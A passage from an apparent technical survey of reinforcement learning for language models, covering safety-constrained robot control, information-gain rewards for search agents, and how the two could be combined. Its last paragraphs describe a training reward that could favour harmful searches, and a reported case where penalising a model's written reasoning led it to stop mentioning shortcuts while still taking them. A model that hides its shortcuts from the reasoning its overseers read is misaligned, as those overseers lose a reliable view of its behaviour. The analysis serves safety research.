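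*SafeDojo* applies the same idea to a vision-language model that controls a robot arm. For each instruction, it simulates 16 attempts in a video model and normalises their rewards and costs separately. It adjusts the multiplier by dual ascent, with a cost limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05.

An attempt's cost is the average of its 16 highest predicted contact probabilities. This emphasises dangerous moments in a long movement. However, three steps of certain contact give a cost of only 3/16 (about 0.19), which is within the limit, so λ would fall if every attempt were like that.

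The method completed tasks without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best alternative in the obstacle layouts used for training. In layouts it had not trained on, it was only competitive with the best method that doesn't use a world model. On a real robot arm, it had the best average result over five tasks.

### Rewards for information gained at each turn

An agent that answers questions by searching the web may take ten turns before it gets a reward. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, add a reward for each search turn:

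gain at turn t = log-probability of the correct answer after turn t − log-probability before it

The training data include the correct answer. After each turn, the method calculates the log-probability that the model would write that answer next, averaged over the answer's tokens. The turn's information gain is the increase in this average. For example, if a search raises the typical probability per token from 10% to 40%, the gain is ln 4, or 1.39. The method normalises these gains separately from the reward for the final answer, then credits each turn with its own gain and all later rewards. The extra calculation adds less than 0.02% to training time.

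The table shows average scores on seven question-answering data sets. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Model size | Final-answer reward only | Information reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 32.3 | 34.6 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | 51.9 | 53.5 | 60.2 |

The smaller model benefited more, probably because it more often got every answer in a group wrong. When the method used probabilities instead of log-probabilities, separate normalisation raised the larger model's score from 58.7 to 59.4.

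In earlier sections, information gain was an agent's estimate of how much its uncertainty about an unknown environment would fall. Wang and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the correct answer to measure whether the model has moved towards it. A search that makes the model confidently wrong therefore has a negative gain, even though it reduces the model's uncertainty. Because the learning target is the answer to one question, the agent gets no credit for learning how the search engine works unless that helps with the answer.

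The method depends on each question having one correct answer. For the question "Who is the author of Childhood?", the data set listed Leo Tolstoy as the answer. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, who also wrote a book with that title, and received a gain of −0.81 even though her name is a valid answer. Wang and colleagues identify such ambiguous questions as the main reason their method did worse than ordinary GRPO on 3.6% of test questions.

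The gains also resemble a potential-based bonus, because they add up to the final log-probability minus the initial one. But the algorithm doesn't cancel the final value, and normalisation changes each turn's reward, so the bonus can still affect which policy is best. *TIPS* (Xie et al.) instead uses a teacher model's probability of the correct answer as a potential, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. It reports that, with a seven-billion-parameter model, word overlap was 13.6% higher than with PPO.

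*InfoPO* (2026) trains agents that have to clarify a user's request. It compares the agent's next action with what the agent would have done if the user's reply had been hidden, and rewards the turn according to the difference. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the action. It measures influence instead of correctness, so a turn could also be rewarded when the reply misleads the agent. The method gives information more weight when the final rewards in a group are nearly equal. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses gains in the probability of the correct answer to decide which partly finished searches to continue, so that more of the training budget goes to informative ones.

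### Combining all three

None of these methods trains a language model on task reward, information and safety cost together. Safe RLHF and its successors don't reward information, and Wang and colleagues' search agents are trained without a safety cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a mathematical framework that covers both safety limits and exploration, with separate experiments on language-model safety and on exploration.

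If the safety cost applies only to a search agent's final answer, training could still reward harmful searches. Suppose a user asks a dangerous question, the correct answer is in the training data, and the model refuses in all 16 attempts. Every attempt then has the same final reward and no safety cost, so both terms vanish after normalisation. Only the information reward would still guide training, because it varies with how close each search came to the dangerous answer. To counter this, a designer would have to penalise harmful steps during the search as well as harmful final answers.

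Costs on intermediate steps can fail if they depend on what the model writes about its behaviour. Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An adjustable multiplier λ would not have corrected the mistake. If λ had depended on the number of shortcuts the model mentioned, it would have fallen as the model stopped mentioning them.
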